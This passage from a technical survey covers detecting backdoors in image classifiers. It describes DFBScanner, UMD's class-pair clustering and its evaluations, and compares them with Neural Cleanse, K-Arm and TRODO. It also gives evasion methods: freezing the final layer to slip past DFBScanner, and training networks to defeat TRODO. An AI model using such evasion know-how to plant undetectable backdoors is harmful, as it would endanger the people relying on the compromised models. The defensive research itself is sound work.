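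A backdoor must raise the infected label's logit when the trigger is present, and training can do this by changing the weights $w_i$ or the constant $b_i$. Yu and colleagues define 62 measures of these numbers, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector and its similarity to the other labels' vectors. For each combination of network design and dataset, they select the measures that work best and average them into one score per label. DFBScanner compares the whole list of scores with the average list from clean networks and flags the network if the two are too dissimilar. The threshold therefore applies to the whole network, and the individual scores are used only to identify the infected label.

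Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner on 120 all-to-all networks, spanning ten attacks and six network designs on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and it flagged all of them. With the same settings, it wrongly flagged 7.1% of 126 clean CIFAR-10 networks and 0.7% of 150 clean GTSRB networks. These results are much stronger evidence on all-to-all attacks than the spiking study's, but they show only that DFBScanner detected the infected networks, not that it identified which class went to which label.

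DFBScanner detected a smaller share of all-to-one backdoors than all-to-all backdoors on CIFAR-10. It detected about 90% of the all-to-one backdoors overall, and only 66% in the smallest design. The paper's explanation is that an all-to-all attack leaves anomalies in every label's weights.

This performance depends on a large reference collection. Yu and colleagues used 160 clean networks and 864 infected ones to select the measures and thresholds, an average of about nine clean and 48 infected networks for each combination of design and dataset. The defender needs no pictures when scanning, but someone must have trained the reference networks beforehand. The collection does not have to include every attack. When it covered a random half of the attacks, detection fell by two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on GTSRB.

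It is less clear whether the clean networks used to set the threshold must be trained in the same way as the suspect network, because Yu and colleagues used the same learning rate and optimiser throughout. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a study of language models, set its threshold at the highest score among a set of clean models. Two other clean models, trained at a quarter of the learning rate, scored 1.05 and 1.06 times that threshold and raised false alarms. BARBIE, which also takes its limits from clean networks, wrongly flagged 62% of clean CIFAR-10 networks in Yu and colleagues' tests, and they suggest that the main reason was the networks' different random starting points.

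Calibrating the threshold did not make trigger size reliable either. Yu and colleagues used the same reference collection to choose a separate Neural Cleanse threshold for each design and dataset, but the method still detected only 53% of infected CIFAR-10 networks and flagged 18% of clean ones. Many of the attacks used warped or picture-specific triggers, which inversion often fails to recover.

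An attacker who knows about DFBScanner can train a clean network, freeze its final layer and then train the backdoor into the earlier layers. This reduced DFBScanner's detection rate to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB. It also lowered the attack's success rate by eight to nine percentage points and the network's ordinary accuracy by two to three, but many attackers would probably accept those losses.

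For a defender without a reference collection, Yu and colleagues compare the suspect networks with each other and flag those whose scores differ unusually from the rest. With one infected network per combination of design and dataset, this found all 18. With three per combination, it found 51 of 54, and it flagged at most one clean network out of 382. But this method is also outlier scoring, applied to networks instead of labels, and it needs most of the networks to be clean. The largest infected share in the test was three networks out of 14, so it is not known how the method would perform if one supplier had infected half of the collection.

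## Finding the infected class pairs jointly

All the infected class pairs in an all-to-all attack share one trigger. If inversion for one infected pair recovers a pattern close to the planted trigger, the recovered pattern should also work on the other infected pairs. There is no particular reason to expect this of a natural backdoor, so a pattern that makes the classifier label cars as trucks may not make it label birds as ships.

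UMD (unsupervised model detection) uses this difference to select suspected class pairs. Xiang, Xiong and Li designed it for attacks in which a single trigger sends any number of source classes to any labels, including all-to-one, single-pair and all-to-all attacks. The defender needs 10 to 20 clean images per class and no reference networks.

### How UMD chooses and scores a cluster

For two class pairs $a$ and $b$, the transferability $T_{ab}$ is the share of pictures from $b$'s source class that receive $b$'s label when they carry the trigger inverted for $a$. The two directions can differ, so $T_{ab}$ need not equal $T_{ba}$. With $K$ classes, the procedure is:

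1. Invert a trigger for each of the $K(K-1)$ ordered class pairs, requiring 90% success on pictures from the source class.
2. Add every trigger to pictures from the other classes and compute the transferability between all the pairs.
3. Start a cluster with the two pairs that have the highest transferability from one to the other. Add one pair at a time, always the one that gives the cluster the highest value of $H$ below, until it has $K$ pairs. Then keep the cluster size with the highest $H$.
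4. Compare the trigger sizes inside the cluster with those outside it.

The value of a cluster $C$ is

$$H(C) = \min_{a \in C} \frac{\sum_{b \in C,\, b \ne a} (T_{ab} + T_{ba})}{2(|C| - 1)} \; - \; \max_{a \notin C} \frac{\sum_{b \in C} T_{ba}}{|C|}$$

The first term takes the member that fits in worst and averages its transferability with the other members in both directions. The second takes the outside pair on which the cluster's triggers work best. A good cluster therefore has triggers that work on every member and fail on everything else. No two members may have the same source class. Adding the best pair at each step can lead to a poor final cluster, so UMD repeats the search from five starting points and keeps the best result. (The published algorithm chooses among clusters of three or more pairs, although the paper elsewhere gives two as the minimum.)

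A search like this returns a cluster even in a clean network, so UMD still has to decide whether the cluster is suspicious. If $z_a$ is the inverted trigger size for pair $a$, the score is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{median}_{a \in C}(1/z_a) - \mathrm{median}_{a \notin C}(1/z_a)}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}_{a \notin C}(1/z_a)}$$

UMD flags the network if $r$ exceeds a cutoff adjusted for the number of pairs in the baseline. With ten classes, this cutoff is about 3.2. UMD runs the whole procedure twice, once with PT-RED's inversion for faint added changes and once with Neural Cleanse's for patches, and either run can flag the network.

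### A small example

Suppose a digit classifier has a backdoor that sends 0 to 3, 1 to 7 and 2 to 5. The pair 4→9 is a natural backdoor, since a small stroke turns many 4s into 9s, and 6→8 is an ordinary clean pair. The table gives made-up transferabilities for these five pairs. Each row is the pair whose trigger the defender inverted, and each column is the pair the defender tested that trigger on.

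| Trigger from | On 0→3 | On 1→7 | On 2→5 | On 4→9 | On 6→8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→3 | | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 1→7 | 0.80 | | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2→5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 4→9 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | | 0.25 |
| 6→8 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | |

The search starts with 0→3 and 1→7 because the transferability in one direction between them, 0.95, is the highest in the table. The average over both directions is 0.875. But their triggers also work on 85% of the pictures for 2→5, which is outside the set, so $H$ is only 0.025. Adding 2→5 lowers the first term from 0.875 to 0.85 and the second from 0.85 to 0.05, so $H$ rises to 0.80. Adding either of the clean pairs would then lower $H$ to −0.05, so the search keeps just the three infected pairs. Without the second term, it would have kept only the first two, since 0.875 is more than 0.85.

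Now suppose the infected pairs have trigger sizes of 10, 12 and 14. Seven clean pairs have sizes of 11, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 70, and the 11 belongs to the natural backdoor. The cluster's median size is 12 and the baseline's is 50. The score is 12.8, far above the cutoff of 2.4 for seven baseline values.

The natural backdoor would score 14.3 if tested alone against these seven pairs, so a test of single pairs would flag this network even if nobody had attacked it. UMD is less likely to flag a clean network because it scores the median of a cluster. If a clean network produced a cluster with sizes 11, 50 and 60, the median would be 50 and the score would be about zero. The search ignores size, so choosing the cluster shouldn't by itself make its triggers look small, which was the problem with leaving out the smallest triggers.

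### The optimal-transfer theorem

Xiang, Xiong and Li prove that transferability separates infected pairs from clean ones under ideal conditions. They consider a set of class pairs in which no two share a source class. For a trigger $\delta$, let $R(\delta)$ be the lowest average error that any classifier of the given design could make in assigning triggered pictures from these pairs to their target labels. Let $R_a(\delta)$ be the lowest error for pair $a$ alone.

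Suppose $\delta$ is ideal for pair $a$, meaning that no trigger has a lower $R_a$. Its transfer error is the smallest error on the other pairs among the classifiers that do best on $a$ with this trigger. The theorem is that the transfer error is as small as any trigger could make it if and only if $\delta$ also minimises $R$, meaning that it is ideal for the whole set.

If an attack succeeds perfectly, the planted trigger is ideal for any set of infected pairs. Applied to two pairs at a time, the theorem then implies that transferability from one infected pair to another is at least as high as from an infected pair to a clean one.

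The guarantee holds only if the attack always works and the inversion recovers a trigger as good as the planted one. The attacks in the benchmark did not meet the first condition, with average success rates between 82% and 94% when all classes were infected. The second condition is harder to check because many patterns can move one class into one label, and the smallest may be a natural pattern that works on no other pair. The proof also assumes that a single combination of trigger and classifier can be optimal for every pair at once.

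The theorem allows ties and does not cover transferability between two clean pairs, which determines the cluster UMD finds in a clean network. It is a good reason to try the statistic, but only experiments can show how many false alarms the statistic causes.

### Results on 280 attacked networks

Xiang, Xiong and Li trained 280 infected networks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, ten for each combination of dataset, attack and trigger, along with ten clean networks per dataset. The five kinds of attack ranged from all-to-one through partial attacks to a random all-to-all assignment. The trigger was either a faint X across the whole picture or a small patch with random colours in a random place. They left out the two Imagenette combinations in which the patch mostly failed.

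They compared UMD with Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and three other detectors:

- K-Arm, the scanner that keeps choosing which label to optimise next, judges a network by the size of the inverted trigger. It does not need to know how many source classes the attacker used.
- ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) first looks for neurons that strongly raise the output for one label. It then searches for a pattern that excites those neurons and measures how many other pictures the pattern moves to the label.
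- MNTD trains a second classifier to recognise infected networks from a large collection of clean and infected examples. All the infected examples here had all-to-one backdoors.

UMD, Neural Cleanse and PT-RED set their thresholds without labelled networks. The other three methods cannot, so the researchers chose their thresholds from the benchmark results, fixing the false alarm rate at about 5% and maximizing the detection rate. They gave K-Arm a separate threshold for each dataset and trigger type, which a real defender could not do.

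| Detector | Threshold chosen with labelled networks | False alarms: CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Imagenette | All-to-all detected, CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | No | 40%, 10%, 10% | 30% | 35% | 15% |
| PT-RED | No | 30%, 80%, 20% | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| ABS | Yes | About 5% overall | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| MNTD | Yes | About 5% overall | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| K-Arm | Yes | About 5% overall | 45% | 75% | 80% |
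| UMD | No | 10%, 10%, 20% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Across all five kinds of attack, UMD detected 91%, 91% and 85% of the infected networks on the three datasets. K-Arm was second with 74%, 87% and 77%. Its relatively good results make sense because an all-to-all attack consists of single-pair attacks with a common trigger, and K-Arm is good at inverting triggers for one source class. PT-RED's 55% detection rate on traffic signs is worthless because it also flagged 80% of the clean networks there.

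UMD's advantage over the older unsupervised detectors on all-to-all attacks is too large to be chance, but its lead over K-Arm on traffic signs was four percentage points with 100 networks, which could be due to chance. K-Arm also had the lower false alarm rate in that comparison, but only because the researchers fixed that rate in advance.

UMD flagged 4 of the 30 clean networks, or 13%, although its 5% setting implies only one or two. Running the test twice explains much of the excess, because two independent tests at 5% would raise an alarm in almost 10% of clean networks. The sample is too small to say more. The published 15% detection rate for Neural Cleanse on Imagenette networks with an all-to-all attack must also be wrong, because excluding the patch leaves ten such networks, and 15% of ten is not a whole number.

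Raising UMD's confidence setting from 95% to 99.9% removed both false alarms on Imagenette but lowered the detection rate for all-to-all attacks there from 100% to 80%. On the other two datasets, the detection rates changed by at most five percentage points and the false alarms remained.

### What the clustering adds to trigger size

Xiang, Xiong and Li measured how much parts of UMD contribute by comparing it with two simpler detectors on CIFAR-10 networks whose trigger was the faint X. One applied a MAD test to the sizes of all 90 pairs. The other ran the same test, then kept a flagged pair only if its best two-way transferability with any other pair was among the ten highest in the network.

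| Detector | Clean networks flagged at 95% confidence | At 99% | At 99.9% | Infected pairs found in all-to-all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes of all pairs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 72% |
| Sizes, then a transferability check | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 53% |
| UMD | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 92% |

Trigger size still helps a lot in identifying infected pairs. The first detector flags the ten pairs with the highest scores, and these included 72% of the infected pairs, compared with about 11% expected for ten random pairs. The researchers note that an even stricter cutoff might have separated clean networks from infected ones, but a defender would not know where to set it.

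The second detector's results show that transferability helps only if it is used well. A high value between two pairs is weak evidence, because clean pairs with the same target label often share a trigger that contains features of the target. A cluster must have high transferability across many source classes and low transferability outside it, which is less likely to happen by chance.

This also explains why UMD works better with fewer pictures. A pattern that must push many pictures into the target class picks up general features of that class, which transfer between clean pairs. UMD did best with more than one picture per class but fewer than ten, PT-RED's default. The researchers suggest starting with 15 or more and halving the number while more than $2K(K-1)$ entries in the transferability table are high. With ten classes ($K = 10$), that is 180 of 8,010 entries. The required success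 rate made little difference as long as it was below 100%.

### Which pairs it names, and repairing them

Detecting a backdoored network is easier than identifying its infected pairs. In the all-to-all networks that UMD detected, it found on average 98% of the infected pairs on CIFAR-10, 86% on traffic signs and 65% on Imagenette. Xiang, Xiong and Li attribute the low Imagenette figure to natural backdoors. When they cut the number of doctored CIFAR-10 pictures used to plant the backdoor from 3,000 to 1,500, UMD still flagged every network but found only 70% of the pairs.

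These figures leave out clean pairs that UMD wrongly flags. The researchers neglect such errors because UMD flags at most $K$ of the $K(K-1)$ pairs, so it can wrongly flag only a small share of the clean ones. But someone acting on the list needs to know what share of the flagged pairs are clean. If UMD flags ten pairs in an Imagenette network and finds 65% of the infected ones, three or four of the ten are wrong.

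They repaired CIFAR-10 networks with two, five, eight or ten infected pairs by applying Neural Cleanse's retraining to each detected pair, using clean pictures from the pair's source class. The average attack success rate fell to 11.2% or less in every group. Accuracy on clean pictures dropped by 1.8 percentage points in the all-to-all group and by at most half a point in the others.

The repair was tested only on networks that UMD had already detected, and it was not compared with retraining on clean pictures alone. The test also used the dataset where UMD finds nearly all the pairs. On Imagenette, the pairs that UMD misses might keep their backdoor, or they might equally lose it because the network learns to ignore a trigger that all the pairs share.

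### Other triggers and several triggers at once

For triggers that no fixed pattern can reproduce, UMD can use the version of PT-RED's inversion that adds a perturbation to an early layer's output. In each of four settings, including all-to-all, UMD then detected nine of ten CIFAR-10 networks with a blended trigger, and it did similarly well on warped triggers. It also detected all ten networks in which an invisible trigger varied from image to image and sent every class to one label.

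Clean-label attacks were harder to detect, and UMD found them in six of ten networks. With so few networks, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

UMD detected eight of ten single-pair attacks, which is surprising for a method that looks for clusters. It could do this because the attacks caused collateral damage, in some cases sending more than 80% of another class's pictures to the infected label, which created extra pairs for UMD to find. A more selective backdoor would create fewer of these pairs.

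A more basic limit is that UMD's search assumes all infected pairs share one trigger. Xiang, Xiong and Li modified it for attacks with several triggers by selecting five clusters in each network, and this version found 28 of 30 triggers. Five were enough for three triggers per network, but a defender has to guess how many clusters to select.

Pairwise scanning restores a clean majority for all-to-all attacks, but not when many labels each have their own trigger. A trigger that sends every class to one label infects $K - 1$ pairs. With $N$ such triggers, each for a different label, the infected share of pairs is $N/K$, the same as the infected share of labels. Three triggers in a ten-class network infect 27 of the 90 pairs. Removing one cluster of nine pairs leaves 18 infected pairs among the remaining 81, and removing all three clusters leaves 63 clean pairs. With ten triggers, every pair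 is infected, so removing clusters cannot leave a clean baseline. UMD therefore solves masking when the infected labels share one trigger, but not when every label in the network has its own.

### How UMD has done in later tests

Two later studies support the claim that older detectors fail on these attacks. *Model X-ray* (2024) trained ten CIFAR-10 networks for each of several attack settings, all with a patch trigger, and measured how well each detector's scores separated them from clean networks. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.88 for all-to-one attacks, but only 0.42 when the attack assigned a label to each of three classes, 0.28 for five classes and 0.44 for all ten. MNTD's AUC stayed close to 0.5 in every setting.

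*Model X-ray* proposes a detector that takes a flat slice through the space of possible pictures, passing through three clean ones. It measures how much of the slice the network assigns to those three pictures' labels, a share that a backdoor usually reduces. Its AUC was 0.82, 0.86 and 0.75 for the same three attacks. The comparison did not include UMD. The detector gives one result per network without comparing labels, but its threshold comes from other networks.

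Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) tested UMD in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, on five datasets with eight kinds of trigger. Half of the networks in each test were clean, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Some of the networks had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small hostile changes to its pictures. The table shows averages over the five datasets for one network design, ResNet-18.

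| Detector | All-to-all, ordinary training | All-to-all, adversarial training | All-to-one, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 23.1% | 17.7% | 55.0% |
| MNTD | 23.8% | 21.1% | 58.1% |
| ABS | 30.4% | 29.3% | 63.1% |
| PT-RED | 31.8% | 27.1% | 52.0% |
| MM-BD | 48.7% | 37.2% | 79.3% |
| K-Arm | 54.2% | 47.7% | 65.0% |
| UMD | 76.1% | 57.7% | 75.4% |
| TRODO | 87.5% | 86.1% | 90.7% |

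UMD was again the best of the older detectors on all-to-all attacks, but its lead was smaller than in its own benchmark. On CIFAR-10 it scored 74.6%. In the original benchmark it detected 95% of infected networks and passed 90% of clean ones, which would give 92.5% on a balanced set. The choice of triggers probably accounts for much of the difference. The original benchmark used two fixed patterns, while five of the eight triggers here change with the picture. Network design also matters. UMD's all-to-all accuracy fell to 67.5% on vision transformers, and was no better than guessing, at 49.4%, on vision transformers with adversarial training.

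Some of the lower scores are hard to believe. Mirzaei and colleagues write that they held ABS to a 5% false alarm rate. A detector with that rate would score 47.5% on a balanced set even if it missed every backdoor, but ABS scored 30.4%. The thresholds or the scoring must differ from the description, and this could affect UMD's figures too, so the ranking is better evidence than the exact percentages.

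TRODO, their own detector, starts from pictures that belong to none of the network's classes. It changes each one slightly to make the network more confident in some label and flags the network if confidence rises unusually far. It doesn't compare labels or class pairs, so masking cannot affect it, but it also can't identify the infected pairs. Its settings come from a clean network of the same design trained on other pictures. When the attacker trained networks to keep this rise in confidence small, TRODO's accuracy on all-to-all attacks fell to 75.9%, about the same as UMD's when the attacker didn't try to evade detection.

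Mirzaei and colleagues found K-Arm more accurate than UMD in each of five rounds of the IARPA competition. The gap was less than one percentage point in one round and 25 points in another, where K-Arm scored 82.0% and UMD 56.9%. These rounds mix universal backdoors with ones that affect particular labels, and they include photo filters as triggers. UMD seems to have an advantage only against attacks that spread one trigger over many labels.

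Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, ran Neural Cleanse and UMD on networks with one infected label. The backdoor was inserted when the finished network's numerical precision was reduced. Neural Cleanse flagged the infected label in seven of nine cases, and UMD identified infected pairs in four. In two of UMD's misses, the clustering had found the infected pairs, but their scores of 2.74 and 3.28 were below its cutoff. Both scores would have exceeded Neural Cleanse's cutoff of 2, so part of the difference comes from UMD's higher cutoff, which produces fewer false alarms. When the attackers adapted their triggers to counter trigger inversion, Neural Cleanse missed the infected label every time and UMD also did much worse.

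### The cost of scanning every pair

Reese and colleagues list heavy computation and careful tuning among the drawbacks of trigger inversion, and inverting every pair adds to both. On one graphics card, UMD took about 0.3 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, 2.5 hours for a traffic-sign network and 4.3 hours for an Imagenette network. That is about 5 seconds per pair for the small traffic-sign pictures and 172 seconds per pair for Imagenette's larger ones. The table uses these two speeds to estimate running times for more classes.

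| Classes | Class pairs | Time at 5 seconds per pair | Time at 172 seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 7.5 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| 43 | 1,806 | 2.5 hours | 3.6 days |
| 200 | 39,800 | 2.3 days | 79 days |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 58 days | 5.4 years |

Xiang, Xiong and Li call the computing time acceptable compared with the time needed to train the network. This is fair for ten classes but not for a thousand. The inversions are independent, so 1,000 graphics cards could finish the largest scan in about two days, but that is far more computing than most buyers of a network would pay for.

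In the competition rounds that Mirzaei and colleagues used, UMD took more than 18,000 seconds per network in its fastest round and more than 90,000 in its slowest, while K-Arm took between 262 and 1,743. Even scanning by label becomes slow with many classes. Yu and colleagues estimated that Neural Cleanse would need more than 24 hours for a network with 200 classes, while DFBScanner took about a millisecond on the same kind of network.

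Computing transferability adds more computation. One pass over the pictures of a class gives a trigger's transferability to all the pairs that start from that class, so the work grows with the number of triggers times the number of pictures. For 1,000 classes with ten pictures each, this means processing about 10 billion triggered pictures. The full transferability table would have nearly a trillion entries.

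Xiang, Xiong and Li suggest saving time as K-Arm does, by concentrating on the most promising candidates. The structure of an all-to-all attack may allow a faster search. Every class is the source of exactly one infected pair, so the 999 pairs that start from any one class must include an infected one. Scanning them at 172 seconds each would take two days on a single card. If the inversion for the infected pair recovers the planted trigger, adding that trigger to pictures of the other classes would show which class the attack sends each of them to. None of these studies includes a test of this shortcut. It would fail if the smallest pattern for the infected pair were natural rather than planted, and an attack that leaves out some classes would require scanning from more than one.

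No shortcut of this kind would help against the universal backdoors of Schneider and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, which infect all 999,000 pairs.
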